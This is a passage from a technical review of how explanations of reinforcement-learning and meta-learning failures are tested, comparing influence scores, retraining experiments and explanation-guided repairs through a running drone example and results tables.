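| LeNet, 44,000 weights | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| ResNet50, a much deeper network | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The scores were more accurate for the image that the network handled worst, which is encouraging for explaining failures. The benefit of weight decay makes sense because it adds the same amount of curvature in every direction, so fewer directions are nearly flat and the matrix *H* is easier to invert. But it doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the correlation for one network was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

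Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, dispute part of this. Basu and colleagues had reported that on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 to 50 units. Epifano and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times for each network design and found no significant effect of width or depth. They think the earlier result came from too few repetitions. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that size is harmless, and on larger datasets they also found that accuracy fell sharply as the networks grew.

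They mainly object to how researchers check the scores. They show two networks where the predicted and measured effects have a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the predictions match the measurements apart from their scale, and in the other they clearly don't. They also tracked the test loss while retraining a network on MNIST and saw sudden jumps, which suggest that the network had left the solution that the scores describe. They conclude that a failed check is no evidence that the scores are wrong. This is fair, but a flawed check can't show that the scores are right either, and an engineer who relies on the scores needs positive evidence.

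The choice of solver can also change the ranking. When *H* is close to singular, researchers often add a small constant, called damping, to its curvature in every direction. Basu and colleagues used 0.001 for one network, and Epifano and colleagues used 0.01. Suppose goal A has a gradient of 1 in a direction with curvature 1, goal B has a gradient of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 0.001, and the failed task is equally sensitive to both directions. With damping of 0.001, B has about five times as much influence as A, but with damping of 0.01, A has slightly more.

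| Method | Size of A's score | Size of B's score |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Damping of 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Pseudo-inverse that ignores curvature below 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |

B has ten times the influence of A, slightly less, or none at all, depending on a setting unrelated to the drone. A sensible precaution is to compute the ranking with several values of that setting and trust only the goals that stay near the top.

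Newer work has made the scores less erratic. Mitsuka and colleagues expect their pseudo-inverse to help in both ordinary supervised learning and meta-learning. RL-IF covers several rounds of reinforcement learning, though its scores agreed only weakly with retraining. Neither method has been shown to produce an accurate short list of training tasks for a meta-policy.

The correlations above compare scores with retraining for one trained network at a time, so they don't show whether a network trained from a different random seed would rank the same examples highest. To check this, the engineers could train several meta-policies from different seeds and compare the top six goals from each. Two lists of six drawn at random from 300 share only 0.12 goals on average, so an overlap of three or four would be far more than expected by chance.

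An explanation of one meta-policy could be correct even if it does not fit another. The first drone, for example, may have settled on passing obstacles on the left for reasons that a second never encounters. But engineers who want to know how to train the next drone need an explanation that holds for more than one seed. Overlap between the lists also does not prove them accurate, because sorting the goals by distance from the corner gives the same list for every seed.

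### From a slight change to a removed task

An influence score is exact only for an infinitesimal change in a task's weight. Removing one item out of *n* changes its weight by 1/*n* of the total, which is about 0.0067 for a flower in Iris, 0.0033 for one of the drone's 300 goals, and 0.00002 for an image in MNIST. The approximation should be better for smaller changes, but their effects are also smaller and harder to detect. Epifano and colleagues suggest that a single example in a large dataset may matter too little for the formula to predict its effect.

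The measured effect can be just as unreliable. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, Basu and colleagues removed single images, trained a little further, and found correlations below 0.15. When they trained the original network for two more passes through the full data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, enough to hide the effect of removing an image. A meta-policy that hasn't finished learning could also improve in the corner just from further training, so an engineer who removes six goals and trains further needs a comparison run that trains equally long on all 300.

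Both teams suggest looking at groups of examples, whose effects are easier to measure. But removing a group is a larger change, so the approximation may be worse. Basu and colleagues cite 2019 work by Koh and colleagues as evidence that the scores remain accurate for groups when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Convexity also isn't enough when the group is a large share of the data. In the example of the drone on a line, the scores predicted a negative loss after the removal of two of the three goals.

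Mitsuka and colleagues scored an image classifier's 8,192 training tasks by their influence on the average test loss, removed the 2,048 with the least helpful scores, and retrained. Accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 66.3% for the full set, and the difference was not significant over five runs. They also used the formula to adjust the trained network as if those tasks had been removed, which gave 66.9%. The formula and retraining agree closely, but both results are so near the full-set accuracy that a useless formula might have agreed as well.

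Mitsuka and colleagues point out that removing a task with a low score may not help, because the scores apply only near the finished model and a task that is unhelpful there may have been useful earlier in training. For example, the drone may have learned to fly from easy goals in the open. Once it can fly, giving those goals more weight might only pull it away from the corner, so they would be scored as harmful. But a new drone trained without them might never learn to hover.

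The starting point of retraining matters for a related reason. Suppose the meta-policy passes obstacles on the left, but without certain goals, passing on the right would be better overall. Further training from the current weights may never find the right-hand route, because every policy in between flies into the pillar. A new run from random weights could learn it. In their smaller experiments, Basu and colleagues found that the two kinds of retraining gave similar results, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for larger models. Engineers who plan to retrain the drone from scratch should also test the explanation that way.

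### A retraining test that would settle the case

Engineers can test a state-level explanation fairly easily in a simulator by changing the drone's action at step 40 and continuing the flight. To test a task-level explanation, they have to repeat meta-training.

1. Test the corner repeatedly with fresh trial flights, and train the original mix from several new seeds, to confirm that the failure persists.
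2. Write down the six named goals and the predicted direction of the effect before any further training.
3. Retrain from scratch with the six goals removed, and again with each of them counted twice.
4. Do the same with six random goals, drawn anew for each seed, and with the six goals nearest to the corner.
5. Use the same number of training flights in every run, and compare the returns after adaptation on new flights to the corner.

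Removing the six goals tests whether they taught the drone the little it knows about the corner. If they did, the return there should fall. Doubling them tests whether the drone fails because they counted too little, in which case the return should rise. If an influence score marks goals as harmful, removing them should raise the return and doubling them should lower it. Measuring the return on other goals also helps, since a change that damages every task equally doesn't explain why the drone fails at the corner.

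| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| With new seeds, the original mix no longer fails | The failure belonged to one training run |
| The named goals matter more than the random and the nearest ones | The explanation found something that a map would not show |
| The named and the nearest goals matter equally, and more than random ones | The mix is a cause, but distance would have been enough to find it |
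| All three groups have about the same effect | The ranking is uninformative, or the mix is not the main cause |

The fourth result would need care, because using too few seeds would also produce it. Suppose the return in the corner varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the engineers want to detect a difference of 10 points between two groups of runs. With *m* seeds per group, the standard error of the difference is 10√(2/*m*). With eight seeds, that is 5 points, and they would miss a real difference of this size about half the time. With 16 seeds, they would detect it about four times in five. At 16 seeds each, the original mix and the six altered ones would take 112 training runs, which is a lot but far fewer than the 4,800 needed to remove each of the 300 goals separately.

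The closest published test is in supervised meta-learning, where Ren and colleagues found that removing the most influential tasks reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. However, they did not compare the most influential tasks with the ones most similar to the test tasks, and they measured general accuracy rather than a particular failure.

No known study has run the full test in meta-reinforcement learning. Liu and Zhu retrain with a focus on the critical tasks, but they also create new variations of them, so a better return could come from the added variety as well as from the choice of tasks. Neither their abstract nor the secondary summary mentions a run with random or nearest tasks in place of the critical ones.

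## What repairs guided by explanations show

A quicker way to check an explanation is to act on it and see whether the model improves. If the engineers give the six named goals more training and the drone then reaches the corner, it is natural to conclude that the explanation was right. But the conclusion is only as strong as the difference between what happens when the explanation is right and what would happen if it were wrong:

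odds after the repair = odds before × P(improvement if right) / P(improvement if wrong)

Suppose the engineers think the explanation has a 50% chance of being right. If the repair would work 90% of the time with the right six goals and 80% of the time with the wrong ones, a success raises their confidence in the explanation to 53%. If the repair would work only 10% of the time with the wrong goals, a success raises their confidence to 90%.

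Repairs often help no matter which tasks or states they target, because they add training and make the data more varied. These invented returns for the corner show how the parts of an improvement could add up.

| What the engineers do | Return in the corner |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −60 |
| Train for longer on all 300 goals | −48 |
| Train for longer and add variations of six random goals | −37 |
| Train for longer and add variations of the six named goals | −30 |

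Only 7 of the 30 points gained between the first and last rows depend on which goals the explanation named. Training for longer accounts for 12 points and the added variations for 11, so comparing only those two rows would overstate the explanation's effect.

A failed repair is just as hard to read, since the engineers may have acted badly on a correct explanation.

### Restarting training from critical states

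*RICE* includes the comparison that this argument calls for, although its agents each learn a single task. Its repair uses the mask's importance scores to decide where training resumes. With probability *p*, the program flies an episode with the original policy, finds the state with the highest score, and resets the simulator to it. Otherwise, the episode begins from the usual starting point. Training then continues with PPO and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

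reward + λ × (output of a fixed random network − a second network's prediction of it)²

The second network learns to predict the first in states that the agent visits often, so the bonus is large only in new ones.

As a control, RICE used the same repair but restarted from randomly chosen states of the episode. Another comparison continued PPO training at a lower learning rate. The table gives average final rewards and, for malware, the percentage of files that got past the detector.

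| Task | No repair | Further training only | Restarts from random states | Restarts from critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
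| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

Critical states gave the best result in every row, but the margin varied widely. On the four simulated robots at the top of the table, restarts from random states achieved 86% to 94% of the gain from critical states, and further training alone achieved 76% to 95%. Without the control, these four results would have looked like strong support for the explanation.

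In the other four tasks, the choice of states mattered much more. Random states achieved 21% of the gain in driving, 33% in mining and 42% with malware, and they made network defence worse than no repair. The malware result is the least certain, because the difference of 9 points is about the size of the standard deviations. Still, these results are the best evidence so far that an explanation itself contributed to a repair, though a simpler rule, such as restarting shortly before a crash, might work as well.

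RICE also tested an older repair from the StateMask paper, which restarts only from critical states. Using the same explanations, the older repair lowered the driving reward from 10.30 to 7.62 and the network-defence reward from −23.64 to −26.98, while RICE's repair raised both. An engineer who had tried only the older repair might have rejected useful explanations. RICE attributes the failures to overfitting, and its own repair also did poorly when every episode began at a critical state. It worked best when the probability of starting at one, *p*, was between 0.25 and 0.5.

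Even where the choice of states mattered, the gain doesn't show that the agent was making mistakes in them. RICE's theoretical argument for critical states assumes that a state's importance rises with

*Q*(*s*, action taken) − average of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all actions

This difference is negative at the pillar, where the drone makes its mistake, and positive at the doorway, so training would restart at the doorway more often. RICE acknowledges a related problem, that the agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state and so learn little from restarting there. The results therefore support a claim about where resuming training is useful, which is weaker than an explanation of why the agent failed.

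The argument also requires the original policy to visit every state the best policy visits. RICE says the method works poorly when the agent has seen too little of the environment. If the drone has never flown to the right of the pillar, there is no state on that side to restart from.

### Blending states from critical tasks

Of these repairs, only the one in Liu and Zhu's 2026 paper targets poor adaptation in meta-reinforcement learning. Its first stage finds the critical tasks by learning task weights. The second adds variations of those tasks to training, which makes the meta-policy "pay more attention" to them, in the abstract's words. The details and figures again come from the secondary summary of the paper.

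To vary a critical task, the algorithm takes two states *s* and *s*′ that the policy visits and blends them:

*s̄* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*s*′

It then starts the agent at *s̄* and records what happens. If the drone visits the points (2, 0) and (6, 4), a λ of 0.25 gives a new starting point at (5, 3). This technique, called mixup, assumes that the blended state is possible, but blending a position to the left of the pillar with one to the right could put the drone inside the pillar.

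Earlier methods draw λ from a fixed distribution. Liu and Zhu learn the distribution, and they choose it to maximise a **conditional mutual information**, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known:

*I*(θ; varied tasks | original tasks) = uncertainty about θ given the original tasks − uncertainty about θ given both

Uncertainty here means entropy, and the tasks are the critical ones. In this calculation, the method treats the meta-parameters θ as uncertain and describes them with a normal distribution. Suppose there is one meta-parameter, and its variance is 4 given the original tasks and 1 given both the original and varied tasks. The information is then ½ log₂(4/1), or one bit. If the varied tasks were exact copies of the originals, the information would be zero.

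Finding the best distribution is another bilevel problem. The inner level computes the distribution of θ with and without the varied tasks, and the outer level adjusts the distribution of λ to increase the information. After *K* such steps, the meta-policy is retrained on the varied critical tasks.

More information in θ about the critical tasks does not necessarily raise the return. Variations could strongly affect the meta-parameters without helping the drone learn anything about the corner. Liu and Zhu therefore need a separate argument that the extra information helps.

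### What the theorems assume

Liu and Zhu prove that their algorithm converges at a rate of *O*(1/√*K*), so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. They also prove that the learned variations add information about the critical tasks without affecting the others. This second guarantee covers only information, and performance on a few of the other tasks fell slightly in the experiments.

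The result about generalisation assumes MAML and a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. Under these assumptions, the variations have the same effect as adding a quadratic term to the training objective:

−θᵀ*H̄*θ

where *H̄* is an average of matrices, one from each critical task. The term restricts the meta-parameters that training can reach, and this tightens a bound on the difference between performance on training tasks and on new ones. With *n* training tasks, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Whether the result holds for other kinds of policy or adaptation is an open question.

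All of these results take the list of critical tasks as given. As summarised, they would apply equally to six goals the engineers had drawn at random, since the proofs concern what the variations do once someone has chosen the tasks. The drone could also still fail in the corner even if the difference between training and new tasks is smaller. The theorems therefore support the augmentation, but whether the first stage picked the right tasks has to be tested in the experiments.

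### Returns on poor tasks and on the others

Liu and Zhu applied their method to an already trained MAML meta-policy and compared it with three other ways to improve MAML. One weights the training tasks, one blends states with a fixed distribution, and one adds regularisation, which discourages the meta-policy from fitting the training tasks too closely. The table shows averages over all the test tasks.

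| | Drone, success rate | Stock trading, total reward | HalfCheetah, return | Ant, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.87 | 359 | −68.9 | 100.6 |
| Task weighting | 0.87 | 362 | −65.1 | 99.9 |
| Regularisation | 0.91 | 363 | −61.2 | 104.2 |
| Fixed augmentation | 0.91 | 389 | −63.5 | 106.4 |
| Augmentation of critical tasks | 0.97 | 421 | −44.7 | 119.2 |

The explanation-guided method did best in all four settings, by clear margins. Fixed augmentation, which doesn't use the explanation, achieved 22% to 48% of that improvement. This comparison can't show whether the rest came from the choice of tasks, the learned distribution of λ, or both.

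Separate figures for the poorly adapted tasks show where the improvement occurred.

| | Poor tasks, before | Poor tasks, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, success rate | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Stock trading, total reward | 71 | 381 | 431 | 431 |

On HalfCheetah, the return on the poor tasks rose from −162 to −55. The repairs did little harm to the other tasks. None of the drone's other tasks got worse, while 2.5% did on HalfCheetah and 5% did in stock trading, where they lost 3.8% on average. This is an impressive result for an engineer who wants to fix a few bad cases without making the rest much worse. The summary doesn't split the results this way for the three rival methods, so it's unclear how much of the improvement generic augmentation would have produced.

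The averages in the two tables are exactly consistent if a fifth of the test tasks are poor ones. For the drone before the repair, 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.87, and the same weighting reproduces the other averages for the drone and stock trading. This suggests that the poor tasks were part of the test set. Neither the abstract nor the summary mentions a separate set of failed tasks for choosing the critical ones, so the same tasks may have been used both to choose the critical tasks and to test the repair.

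If they did, regression to the mean would exaggerate the gain on the poor tasks, but it can't explain the whole result. It would also lower performance on the other tasks and leave the overall average unchanged. The average for stock trading rose by 62, and performance on the other tasks did not fall.

More seriously, the method would have chosen training tasks to suit the same tasks later used to measure its success. That is acceptable if the engineers care only about those goals. To claim that the drone will now handle other goals in the same corner, they would have to test it on goals that were not used in the selection.

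### How much the choice of tasks contributed

No known experiment ran the repair on random or lowest-weighted tasks. The closest substitute is the experiment that varied the number of critical tasks. Longer lists did worse than the best list but still better than plain MAML. The drop suggests that the choice of tasks matters, but the longer lists still contained the top-ranked tasks, so it doesn't show how well the repair would have worked without them.

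Additional experience is another possible cause, because blended states require new interaction with the environment and the repair adds a round of training.

The weak result for task weighting is puzzling at first, because the first stage also weights tasks. If the rival method targeted the same failed tasks, its failure would suggest that reweighting alone can't fix them and that the variations produced most of the improvement. The summary doesn't specify which tasks it targeted. A large gain in the outer objective of Liu and Zhu's own search, using the best weights, would support the explanation even without augmentation.

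### Nudging a finished classifier

Mitsuka and colleagues tested a repair that needs no retraining. TLXML's influence function gives the rate at which the meta-parameters change as a training task gains weight, so they multiply that rate by a chosen amount ξ and move the meta-parameters accordingly:

change in θ = ξ × dθ/dε

A ξ of −1 approximates removing the task, and a positive ξ strengthens it. The researchers applied this to the image classifier from their retraining test, adding up the changes for its 2,048 least helpful tasks. The drone on a line from the earlier example behaves similarly when the engineers weaken the goal at 0 to help with the failed goal at 3.

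| ξ | Drone's starting point | Drone's loss at 3 | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 1.67 | 1.78 | 66.3% |
| −1 | 2.22 | 0.60 | 66.9% |
| −2 | 2.78 | 0.05 | 67.2% |
| −4 | 3.89 | 0.79 | 67.4% |
| −8 | 6.11 | 9.68 | 65.9% |
| Retraining without the tasks | 2.50 | 0.25 | 66.7% |

The steps to 67.2% and 67.4% were statistically significant over five training runs. Retraining gave no significant improvement, even when Mitsuka and colleagues left out only 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tasks.

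Since a task starts with a weight of 1, a ξ of −4 gives it a weight of −3. No ordinary training set has tasks with negative weights, which taken literally would mean training the classifier to do badly on them. The best setting therefore goes well past removal, which would only lower the weight to 0. In the drone's case, a ξ of −2.4 would put the starting point exactly at 3, which removing the goal at 0 can't do. The update can beat retraining because whoever applies it can choose how far it goes.

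Weakening the tasks with the most harmful scores also improves accuracy almost by design. The formula predicts that the test loss will change by ξ times the total score of the chosen tasks, so the loss should fall as long as the step is small. Success shows that the scores give a useful direction for adjusting the finished classifier. To explain how training produced that classifier, the scores would also have to predict what happens when it is trained without those tasks, and in that case the gain disappeared.

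Strengthening the 2,048 most helpful tasks worked a little better, reaching 68.0% accuracy at ξ = 2, but accuracy fell to 59.5% at ξ = 8. On test tasks from different image categories, weakening the least helpful tasks raised accuracy from 42.9% to as much as 45.2%. These peaks are the best of 40 settings for each test set, so they are somewhat inflated. But accuracy mostly rises and falls smoothly as ξ changes, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

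Mitsuka and colleagues scored the training tasks by the loss on 1,024 test tasks and do not describe a separate set for measuring the improvement. They also do not report an update with randomly chosen training tasks, which would be quick to try. Because the scores of all the training tasks should add up to about zero, a large random group should have almost no predicted effect. If updating with such a group still improved accuracy, something other than the scores would explain the improvement.

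### Repairs that change the reward or the data

UTILITY, the method that lists an agent's misleading actions, uses both levels of its explanation in the repair. Liu and Zhu start from *r̂*, the reward function for which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, and train the agent on a modified reward:

new reward = *r* + *w*(*s*, *a*) × (*r* − *r̂*)

Here *r* is the true reward, and *w* is a learned function that sets how strongly to correct the difference in each state. The agent maximises the new reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied, subject to a limit on how often it takes the listed misleading actions. An outer search then adjusts *w* to maximise the true return.

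Liu and Zhu report that UTILITY outperformed leading methods on simulated robots, and prove that the algorithm reaches a global optimum. But the outer search could succeed even with a wrong *r̂*. Suppose the true reward for some action is 1 and the best modified reward is 1.6. With the correct *r̂* of 0.4, a *w* of 1 gives 1.6. With a wrong *r̂* of 0.7, a *w* of 2 gives the same result. If *w* is flexible enough, any *r̂* that differs from *r* can produce any modified reward.

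Liu and Zhu found that this form of the reward worked much better than learning a new reward function from scratch, which suggests that *r̂* still contributes something. The difference between the two rewards may help guide the search, though a formula that starts from the true reward may simply be easier to optimise. Replacing *r̂* with a scrambled version, and the listed actions with random ones from the same episodes, would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the search.

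Work on language models by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) raises the same difficulty with training data. Their repair weakens the human-preference examples whose features best match a bad answer. Lowering the score of one example tends to lower the scores of other answers with similar features, even if the example was never in the training set. The answer could therefore improve whether the examples caused the bad answer or merely resembled it. Weakening random examples wouldn't settle this, because they would lack the resemblance. A better control would weaken similar examples that were not used in training.

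### The repairs side by side

| Explanation | Repair | Comparison | Gain | What the gain shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states from a mask | Restart training there, with a bonus for exploring | The same repair from random states | Best in all eight tasks, but by little on the four robots | The choice of states matters in some tasks; it doesn't show that the agent erred there |
| Critical tasks from learned weights | Blend their states and retrain | MAML, task weighting, fixed augmentation, regularisation | Drone success from 0.87 to 0.97 overall, and from 0.55 to 0.93 on poor tasks | The whole procedure works; the part due to the choice of tasks is unknown |
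| Least helpful tasks by influence score | Shift the meta-parameters once | Retraining without those tasks | Accuracy from 66.3% to 67.4%; no significant gain from retraining | The scores give a useful direction for the finished model, but don't show that the tasks harmed training |
| Inferred reward and misleading actions | Modify the reward and limit those actions | Leading methods for improving agents | Higher returns on simulated robots | The combined repair works; a higher return alone doesn't confirm the explanation |
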